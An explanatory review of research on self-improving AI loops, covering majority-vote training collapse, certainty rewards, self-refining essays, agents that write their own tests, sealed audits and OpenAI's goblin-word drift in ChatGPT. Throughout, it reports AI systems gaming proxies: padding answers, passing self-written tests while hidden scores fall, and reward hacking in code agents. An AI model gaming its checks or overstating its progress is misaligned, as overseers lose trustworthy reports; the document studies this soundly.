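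This also means that the validator can miss any wrong answer once enough samples agree on it, so its blind spot isn't fixed.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran this loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems and received a reward for each solution whose answer matched the majority. For comparison, they trained the same model on true answers. They tested both versions on separate competition problems, including the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American exam.

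Voting worked about as well as true answers with 12,000 training problems from the MATH collection, or with 919 from older AIME papers, and at its best it roughly doubled test accuracy. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three-quarters of the level eventually reached with true answers, and then collapsed.

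During the collapse, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a boxed 1 and some incoherent text. Its entire response to a problem about counting certain perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and the boxed 1.

On the easier MATH problems, accuracy also collapsed, but only after more than two passes through the data. Similarly, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO.

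The early gains are harder to interpret than the collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One suspected reason is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. But when Shafayat and colleagues trained on MATH, rewards based on voting still worked as well on that exam as rewards based on true answers, so a leaked test is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

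### How training sharpens what the model already prefers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, attribute both the gains and the losses to "sharpening", in which rewards for agreement or confidence strengthen a model's existing preferences without adding new knowledge. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

Suppose the majority answer to a question has a share p of the model's samples. With a KL penalty of weight β, one complete update raises that share to

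p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 25% reaches 48% after one update, then 71%, 87% and 95%. A single training step produces only part of this change. To check the prediction, He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. On four problems, the majority answer stayed the same throughout, while its share of the samples rose from 7–15% to more than 98% after 50 steps.

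He and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100% as long as the same answer keeps winning. If that held for every question, the loop would end up giving the starting model's majority answer to each one. This would usually be an improvement, because a majority vote tends to be more accurate than a single sample, but the loop could never correct a majority that started out wrong.

The proof therefore explains the early gains better than the collapse. For a model to answer "1" to everything, the winning answers must change on almost every question. This probably happens because the model uses the same weights for every question, so a habit rewarded on some questions can spread to the rest.

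### Rewards for certainty

A certainty reward scores each solution without a vote, based on the probabilities the model assigned to possible words while writing it. He et al. compared four such rewards with majority voting, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the DAPO problems.

The simplest certainty reward is the probability the model assigns to its whole solution. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token solution scores about 0.35 and a 100-token solution about 0.00003. Under this reward, the model's answers became too short.

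Taking the average log-probability per token removes that penalty on length but lets the model raise its reward by adding predictable tokens. The 10-token solution has an average of −0.105. If the model adds 90 repetitive tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to −0.020. The model learned to pad its answers with repetition. It did the same when it was rewarded for low entropy, that is, for concentrating probability on a few possible next tokens.

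The fourth reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every possible next token as equally likely. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting, but self-certainty also brought smaller improvements.

Training on majority-vote answers at first matched or beat training on true answers, but test accuracy then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps of one such run. The formula for wrong labels predicts a fall like this. When samples are scattered, a wrong answer can differ from a wrong label and so correctly go unrewarded. This happens less often as the samples converge, and once they all agree, the rewards are correct only where the label is correct.

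He and colleagues could change when the model collapsed, but almost no setting prevented it. With majority voting, the model collapsed within 180 steps when it wrote 32 solutions per problem and within 220 when it wrote 16. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for one full pass through the data. More samples make each vote more reliable, but they also strengthen the push toward the winning answer. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Even the most stable settings failed by roughly 1,000 steps.

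The starting model strongly affected how soon fewer than 1% of rewards were correct. He et al. found that this took from 34 steps for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to 383 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Models that took longer to reach that point also tended to gain more from training on true answers, so the researchers suggest, based on results from seven models, using a short run of majority voting to choose a base model.

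### Where these rewards remain useful

Majority voting can run for a long time on small sets of problems without collapsing. He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model for 600 steps on random samples of the DAPO problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, the KL divergence reached 0.057, about half the level it reached with 512.

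With only 32 problems, a model can settle on a separate answer to each. All its samples for a problem then earn the same reward, so the vote no longer changes the model. In a large set, the model keeps encountering problems on which its samples disagree, and a general habit such as always answering "1" raises the reward on all of them. Shafayat and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, though neither team tested the mechanism directly.

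Test-time training uses this stability. Operators train the model on the questions they want answered, without seeing the answers. Zuo and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME from 12.9 to 40.2, according to Gupta and Joshi. But a majority vote also beats a single answer, and it needs no training. Shafayat and colleagues found that test-time training gained fairly little over a vote among 32 answers from the untrained model.

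Training on wrong labels can even improve accuracy on other questions. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. The model made these errors more consistently, but its accuracy rose on two separate sets of competition problems, apparently because it also became more decisive on problems where it already leaned toward the right answer.

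Easy problems also help. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of the DAPO problems where the model's votes were most lopsided, which can be selected without an answer key. Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained stable for three passes over these roughly 5,800 problems, far more than the 512 that were enough for a collapse in the other study. It performed about as well as it did with true answers on the full set. Its samples soon agreed about 90% of the time, so switching to a fixed answer could have added little reward. The two studies used different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much difficulty matters relative to the number of problems.

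### What average accuracy hides

Sharpening can raise average accuracy while removing correct answers. Suppose a model solves six of ten problems in 60% of its attempts and the other four in 20%, for an average of 44%. The right answer wins the vote on the first six, but a wrong answer wins on the other four. After complete sharpening, the model's average rises to 60% because it always solves the first six, but it never solves the other four, which it used to solve occasionally.

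Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis by Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) that found such losses in real models trained by majority voting. Across three models, 21.6% of problems were lost and only 0.7% newly learned, while average accuracy held steady or rose. Operators who track only average accuracy would miss these losses. Those who track the vote would miss them too, because the samples agree more than before.

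Training with a certainty reward rarely corrected a model's mistakes when He and colleagues trained it separately on each of 25 problems. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its original answer.

### Models that check their own answers

A model can also grade its own work by judging each solution separately instead of rewarding agreement. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic, so the generation-verification gap should be large.

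The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, then recovered to above half. The true score kept rising, and the model did much better than with a certainty reward. The result depended on how well the model could follow checking instructions. A base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

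Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested self-checking on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and the others always lie. The model judged each of its solutions several times, and the researchers kept only those with sufficiently consistent verdicts. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions.

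| Training of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round of self-checking | 40.7% |
| Three rounds of self-checking | 44.1% |
| Self-checking, with puzzles ordered from easy to hard | 44.8% |
| True labels | 53.3% |

The model improved without collapsing but levelled off well below the result with true labels. A 1-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing, probably because its verdicts were too unreliable. When a 12-billion-parameter model also criticised and revised its solutions over several turns, it nearly closed the gap, reaching 52.8% compared with 53.6% for true labels. Qi and colleagues ran only a few rounds of training on fixed batches of pairs, which gives a model less opportunity to exploit its own judgement than hundreds of reinforcement learning steps do.

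### What a little outside evidence can fix

Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, fewer than 200, and used their true answers only to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so this small sample was enough to find a model close to its best, although early stopping can't produce further gains.

They also tried taking the majority labels from the starting model and keeping them fixed. Training became much more stable, with results comparable to the original loop's. A model that answers "1" to everything gets little reward from fixed labels, because they differ from question to question. But the fixed labels keep the starting model's mistakes.

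Freezing a certainty reward doesn't offer the same protection. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model learned to exploit a frozen self-certainty scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the model held up for all 150. A frozen scorer still grades new text, so the generator can search for text that the scorer overrates.

Other methods try to stabilise training without any outside signal. Gupta and Joshi conclude that these methods delay the collapse but can't correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

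Even a poor outside check can improve a vote if it is used to weight answers rather than discard them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi review, used a tool-based checker whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Giving extra weight to the answers it approved beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers it rejected made results worse, presumably because this also removed many correct votes.

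A formal proof is a much stricter test. *JURY-RL* (2026) let the model vote on an answer and then required a proof of that answer in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Gupta and Joshi, this worked as well as training on true answers for three models across nine benchmarks. In one comparison, the average scores were 35.40 with the proof check and 35.56 with true answers.

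A valid proof shows only that the formal statement is true, and the translation of the question into Lean may be wrong. The method's approvals were correct 84.5% of the time. The method also works only on questions that Lean can express, so it couldn't grade explanations of why a wing produces lift.

Where no such check exists, operators can supply true answers for some of the problems. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when they targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

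One possible reason is that labeling randomly chosen problems leaves most of the hard ones to the vote. The model's answers rarely agree on those problems, so it can gain a lot of reward by switching to one fixed answer. If the labels cover the problems with the most disagreement, the vote grades only problems the model already answers consistently, and switching to a fixed answer gains much less reward.

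## Loops that rewrite text or code without training

A loop can drift even if its generator's weights never change. The effects of selection then build up in whatever the loop saves and feeds back to the model in the next round, such as a draft, prompt, memory file or program, much as they would in the weights if the loop trained the model.

### How a draft carries errors forward

Suppose the science loop revises its answers instead of training on them. The generator writes an explanation of lift, the judge comments on it, and the generator rewrites it. The false account of lift appears in 2% of first drafts. Because the judge likes tidy explanations, each revision adds the false account to 5% of the drafts that lack it and removes it from only 1% of the drafts that contain it. If p is the share of drafts with the error, the share after the next revision is

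next p = 0.99p + 0.05(1 − p).

The error appears in 24% of drafts after five revisions and 40% after ten, and eventually levels off at 83%. That level depends only on how often revisions add and remove the error, so a cleaner first draft would delay reaching it but not lower it.

The model stays the same, so if it started again from scratch, it would still make the mistake 2% of the time. The KL divergence between the current and starting models is zero, so a KL penalty can't limit this kind of drift, and testing the model alone can't detect it. Starting again removes the drift but also loses whatever the revisions improved.

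### Essays that improved only in the judge's ratings

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's ratings of essays with human ratings as the essays were repeatedly rewritten. The 23 essays were personal essays that students had written for college applications. One copy of a language model judged each essay, rating it from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and another copy used that feedback to rewrite it. Each essay went through five rewrites. Each version was rated by three people using the judge's rubric, and nobody rated two versions from the same sequence.

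With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar ratings. The judge's ratings then climbed well above the readers' ratings, which fell in the last round. The rubric covered grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, descriptive detail, and style. Both sets of ratings kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge also overrated the rewritten essays, but the readers' ratings rose in the later rounds too.

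The judge's ratings depended heavily on its access to earlier rounds. Another copy of GPT-3.5 rated each version without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, and its ratings stayed close to the readers'. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. The judge's ratings diverged from the readers' when both models saw one earlier round, and diverged further when both saw three. When one model saw one round and the other saw three, the difference between the judge's and readers' ratings was no longer statistically significant.

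Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge make the same mistakes because they are the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the copy that rated the essays without the history was also the same model. Perhaps the judge gave higher scores to essays that followed its earlier advice, but the experiment didn't test this or use different models for the two roles. With only 23 essays per setting, the lack of a significant gap doesn't prove that the gap disappeared.

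Jane Pan and colleagues report that in a separate study by Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024), a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. The study used simulated people instead of real readers. As with an incomplete rubric, even a perfectly accurate engagement score wouldn't have prevented this, because it doesn't measure toxicity.

More recent loops also raised their judges' scores. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a model revised patent drafts for nine inventions over several rounds. In its fastest setting, the judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 when the model received the judge's detailed feedback, and to 6.33 when it revised without that feedback. About 70% of the gain didn't require the feedback. The rest could reflect better drafts or drafts better suited to this judge. The paper warns against treating a gain in the judge's score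 as an equal gain under professional evaluation.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) describes a similar loop for research papers. It covered 57 papers that had failed an earlier round of review and were then revised based on a language model's comments. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers by people and from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers by language models. Some of this increase may be regression to the mean, since papers selected for their low scores tend to score higher on a second reading even if nobody changes them. Neither study's rise in judge scores shows that experts would prefer the revised texts.

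### Agents that write their own tests

An agent that edits a program often also writes the program's tests, so the validator can change along with the work. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies this with programs that play Atari games.

Each agent started with a weak program and an initial set of tests. In each of ten rounds, it read the code and the test results and submitted new versions of the program and the tests. The tests produced a self-score from 0 to 1. The researchers separately measured how well the program played in hidden games and never showed the agent these scores. The hidden games also behaved differently from those the agent knew. For example, the game might sometimes repeat the previous move instead of making the one the program chose.

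Guo and colleagues tested seven models on five games without any protection against bad changes. All 35 model-game combinations ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the final programs scored below the reference score for random play. GPT-5.5's self-score was 1.00 in every game, yet its Pong program lost by the maximum 21 points and its Seaquest program scored zero.

Some of this gap comes from the changed conditions, which the agents couldn't have included in their tests. But that probably doesn't explain all the programs that did worse than random play. Some agents never found a useful strategy, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the hidden score on Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball against bricks, reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. Nearly all of the agent's own tests passed throughout the run.

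An agent doesn't have to cheat for this to happen. If it misunderstands how the ball bounces, it can build the same mistake into both the program and the tests, so the tests pass.

### How a sealed audit changed the results

Guo and colleagues first tried to improve the self-written tests. One rule allowed only changes that made the tests stricter. Another required each new program to beat a trivial one on a check the agent had written. Under each rule, four of six models had a lower average Breakout score than with no protection. A stricter test can still check the wrong thing, and a new program can beat a trivial one while playing worse than its predecessor.

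A third method, the self-test gate, kept the previous program and tests when the agent's own tests didn't support the new version.

The researchers' main method, SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop), adds an audit that the agent can't see or change. The system runs the current program and the proposed one on a fixed set of hidden games. If the new program does clearly worse, the system keeps the old program and its tests. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its proposal. The final performance measurement uses a different set of games and doesn't affect which programs the system keeps.

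The table gives average Breakout scores over three runs, plus or minus half the difference between the best and worst runs. Random play scores 1.7, and the human reference score is 30.5.

| Model | No protection | Self-test gate | SEAL | Same audit, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
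| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | timed out | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

SEAL raised the average for all six models, which would happen by chance about one time in 64 if it had no effect. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Gemini-3-Flash is the only model whose spreads are narrow enough to rule out overlap between the unprotected runs and those with SEAL. Revealing the audit's numerical scores lowered the average for five models. This fits the idea that agents begin to optimise for any score they can see, but most of these differences are also small compared with the spread.

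The conditions in the table could also differ in how many new programs the agents proposed. When Guo and colleagues gave four of the models the same number of proposals in each condition, the average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with SEAL. All three conditions reached similar peaks, but the unprotected agents finished an average of 6.9 points below theirs, compared with about half a point in the other two conditions. In this comparison, the self-test gate, which keeps the old version when the agent's own tests favour it, provided about four-fifths of SEAL's benefit without a hidden audit.

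SEAL's acceptance rule also leaves room for gradual decline. If b is the current program's audit score and c is the new program's, the system accepts the new one when

c ≥ b − slack.

The slack prevents the system from rejecting a program over a small random difference. It is the larger of a fixed minimum and a set fraction of b. But each accepted program becomes the standard for the next one. If the fraction were 10%, ten changes that each used the full slack would leave the program with about 35% of its original score.

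The audit can also rank programs wrongly. In a longer run, SEAL accepted two early programs and rejected all 19 later ones. The second accepted program raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score on the separate hidden evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8.

On three other games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Space Invaders), each tested with four models, SEAL's final score was higher in nine of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in one. The largest difference in average score was for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Ms. Pac-Man, where the average rose from 204 ± 140 to 1,092 ± 213.

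### What an agent can tell from its own evidence

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit for any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let α be the probability that the gate rejects a change that does no harm, and β the probability that it accepts a change that makes the program worse. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of evidence after harmless and harmful changes. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible observations, between a set's probability after a harmless change and its probability after a harmful one. TV is 0 if the evidence has the same distribution in both cases and 1 if it always separates them.

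Suppose an agent's only evidence about a change is whether all its tests pass, which they do after 95% of harmless changes and 85% of harmful ones. The total variation distance (TV) between the test results for harmless and harmful changes is then 0.10, so the probabilities of rejecting a harmless change and accepting a harmful one must add up to at least 0.90. A gate that accepts a change whenever all the tests pass has error probabilities of 0.05 and 0.85, which add up to exactly 0.90. Under any rule, at least one of the two error rates is 45% or more.

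Any gate accepts a change when the evidence falls in some set of observations. If that set has probability P₊ after a harmless change and P₋ after a harmful one, then α = 1 − P₊ and β = P₋, so α + β = 1 − (P₊ − P₋). By definition, P₊ − P₋ can't exceed TV, so α + β can't be less than 1 − TV. The signal factor J introduced earlier is 1 − α − β here, so it can't exceed TV either.

Analyzing the same evidence more carefully can't overcome the limit, but new evidence can relax it. If an outside audit passes 90% of harmless changes and 20% of harmful ones, TV rises to at least 0.70. Following the audit alone would then lower the sum of the two error rates to 0.30.

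Self-written tests can be useful despite this limit. If they reliably separate good changes from bad ones, TV is close to 1 and the agent may need no other evidence. The inequality explains how self-written tests can fail but doesn't predict how often they will.

### Self-written tests for business software

In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues studied self-written tests on more practical jobs, such as checking invoices, handling airline bookings and making slides. A builder model interviews a simulated business user and then writes an agent to do the job. It also creates its own benchmark and uses it to improve the agent before submitting the agent. The researchers then score the agent on hidden cases.

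In 86 of 132 builds (65%), the agent reached a near-perfect score on the builder's own benchmark. In 26 builds, it did so on the first attempt, leaving the builder nothing to improve by its own measure. Scores on the hidden cases were much lower. The median self-written benchmark had only 7.5 cases, which may be one reason the agents passed so easily.

Srivastava and colleagues analysed 24 improvement steps from 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8. The self-assigned grade rose an average of 16.9 points per build, while the hidden score rose 3.2. The analysis excludes eight builds that reached the maximum self-grade at the first evaluation, so it may leave out some of the weakest tests.

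The self-grade tracked the direction of changes in the hidden score better than their size. Both scores changed in 11 steps, and they moved in the same direction in 10 of them. In another 6 steps, the self-grade rose while the hidden score stayed the same. These figures come from one model and a small number of steps.

Turning this improvement process on or off had no detectable effect on the final scores in a comparison of 252 builds by three models, each in two agent frameworks. The estimates were uncertain by about 7 to 13 points either way, so the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit.

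The interviews suggest one way self-written tests fall short. The best model learned 65% of the requirements from the simulated user, while human participants learned 83%. A builder that never hears about a requirement is likely to leave it out of both the agent and the tests, so the tests can't reveal the omission.

### When someone else supplies the tests

An agent can't make a fixed, external test suite easier to pass, and scores stay comparable from round to round. Guo and colleagues argue that tasks with a fixed specification differ from their Atari tasks for this reason, although they didn't test the difference. But a fixed suite can still have gaps, and other experiments show how much those gaps matter.

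In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference, Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang gave agents two kinds of task. In the first, agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. They could see how fast each kernel ran on its own, while a hidden test measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. In the second, agents tried to improve algorithms for 10 problems such as scheduling and packing. They saw scores on some of the test cases, while the hidden test used the full set. Each run lasted 100 steps.

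The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the hidden one didn't. This happened in 73.8% of kernel runs and 46.8% of algorithm runs. Without countermeasures, the rates for the three models ranged from 70.5% to 84.0% on kernels and from 33.3% to 55.7% on algorithms.

Some of the cases counted in these rates may be real but minor improvements, so the rates don't measure how often an agent tried to cheat. Any visible speed-up counts, however small. A kernel can also be faster on its own without speeding up the whole model, because other calculations may take most of the time.

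The share of kernel tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a hidden improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The paper's abstract calls these figures rates of reward hacking, but the main text describes them as the difference between the two shares.

The researchers also asked the models to review their own progress for signs of reward hacking. When the models did this after a random 15% of steps, the rate of reward hacking on kernels fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but at 10% and 20% it was slightly higher than without reviews. There is no obvious reason why only 15% should work, so the reduction may be partly chance. Reviewing every visible improvement lowered the rate on kernels to 59.1% but raised it on algorithms from 44.1% to 64.8%.

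*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) extended the same group's work to larger programs, using 30 tasks that each had a written specification. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests check combinations that the specification already requires. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

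Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed in combination. Giving the agents added tests of combined features reduced the gap for a database from 35 points to 9, but giving them broader tests increased the gap for a C compiler by 25 points.

Another C compiler shows how a large gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise without cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 had built the compiler under human supervision, using a public collection of more than 900 test programs, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones that it should have rejected. The public collection contained only valid programs, so the developers had never tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

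### A loop that selects on hidden scores

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested a loop that uses hidden scores to select changes. One agent proposes changes to the code of a second agent, which tries to improve programs for machine learning and related tasks. The second agent can see only the public scores of its solutions. The system keeps a change to the second agent's code only if the resulting solutions score better on hidden data.

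Over eight days, the system tried 99 changes and accepted seven. The agent's average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what would happen if none of the proposed changes made any difference and the scores varied only by independent random noise. The second score would be a new record half the time, the third a third of the time, and so on. With 99 proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is

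1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

If the noise follows a bell curve, the best score would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the first, even though nothing had improved. Seven accepted changes is not far above 4.2, and two further runs by Srikanth and colleagues had only two and four.

The results on other tasks are stronger evidence. On four benchmarks that were not used for selection, the final agent matched or beat an agent that the researchers' company had developed over two years. One of these benchmarks involved weather forecasting, which none of the selection tasks covered.

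The rate of reward hacking also fell during the run, from 55% to 32% on kernel tasks, which the system had not used for selection either. The rate for the company's own agent was 39%. Selecting on hidden data may have removed changes that helped the agent only on public scores. However, these results come from a single run, and the company was testing its own system.

Repeated runs are still uncommon in this field. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reviewed 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. The researchers evaluated the result on tasks they hadn't used for selection in 60% of the studies, but reran the whole loop and checked the results of at least two runs in only 22%. A language model did much of the initial coding of the studies for this review. In a random sample that people also coded, the figures were lower, at 45% and 14%.

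## A production case: creature words in ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

Most of the loops described so far ran in experiments, where researchers could compare the proxy score with a separate measure of quality. OpenAI has described a similar drift in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes one answer that users reported, which included the explanation "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

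The main source for this case is *Where the goblins came from*, which OpenAI posted on 29 April 2026. It traces ChatGPT's habit of using creature words to a reward for a playful writing style.

### How a reward for playfulness spread the goblins

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Choosing it gave the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. The prompt described a playful, enthusiastic mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also trained its models with reinforcement learning, using a reward designed to encourage this personality.

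That reward was the validator. It tended to give higher scores to answers with creature metaphors, though no one intended this. Mother Jones attributes the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they came from people, a reward model or a language-model judge.

Training made the high-scoring answers more probable, so the model's training outputs contained more creature words. Some model outputs then became examples for fine-tuning, which is a normal part of OpenAI's process. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an OpenAI post about an earlier episode, describes fine-tuning on responses written by humans or by existing models. A model fine-tuned on outputs with more creature words starts with a higher rate of them, and any further selection builds on that rate.

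OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit also appeared without that prompt, which can happen because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. When OpenAI tracked answers with and without the prompt during training, goblin and gremlin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if they had doubled from 4% to 8% of Nerdy answers, they might have risen from 0.05% to 0.1% of other answers.

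### How OpenAI found the cause

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find these increases especially alarming at the time. It published no base rates for either word.

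The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", as Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* recounts. This time OpenAI found that the mentions came disproportionately from users of one personality. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the relative rate:

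(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response from the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

OpenAI then examined the rewards, using its coding agent Codex to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

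That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't mean that 76.2% of answers with goblins scored higher than answers without them. It also doesn't measure the size of the advantage, because a dataset in which creature words raised the score slightly counts as much as one in which they raised it a lot.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also led it to identify "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

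OpenAI says that the goblins, unlike some other faults, did not show up as a drop in an evaluation score or a jump in a training metric. An evaluation that grades one answer at a time is unlikely to penalize a single "little goblin", which OpenAI admits could even be charming. The problem was how often the phrase appeared across thousands of answers. The Nerdy reward couldn't reveal it either, since answers with more creatures generally scored higher. Counting words revealed the rise, but only after someone had suggested which words to count.

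### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and creature words became less common in answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers. The traffic figures imply that if former Nerdy users then saw goblins only as often as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% without any change to the model's weights.

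The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI knew the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI employees noticed the words as soon as they began testing the model in Codex.

As a stopgap, the company added an instruction telling Codex never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) posted the wording on 28 April. The instruction suppressed the words in one product but didn't change the model's weights. OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the creature words back.

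Outsiders found this instruction before OpenAI explained it. Mother Jones credits Wired with the first report, on 28 April, a day before OpenAI's post.

### What supports OpenAI's explanation

Evidence for the rise in creature words also comes from outside OpenAI. The LMSYS Arena voting site posted a plot of how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words, though the plot doesn't show what caused the rise. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the Arena as confirming the trend and adding that its own set-up had no instruction against mentioning creatures.

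*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also shows how easily a quick test can miss such a habit. Its author spent about an hour asking five GPT models short questions, ten times each. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once in ten answers, and the three newer models never did. The author took the results as evidence against training from human feedback as the cause. But if a word appears in one answer in 1,000, ten answers have only a 1% chance of containing it. Most of the questions also asked for a single word, which left no room for a metaphor. One reader replied that after they asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and praised its goblins, the creatures turned up every other turn.

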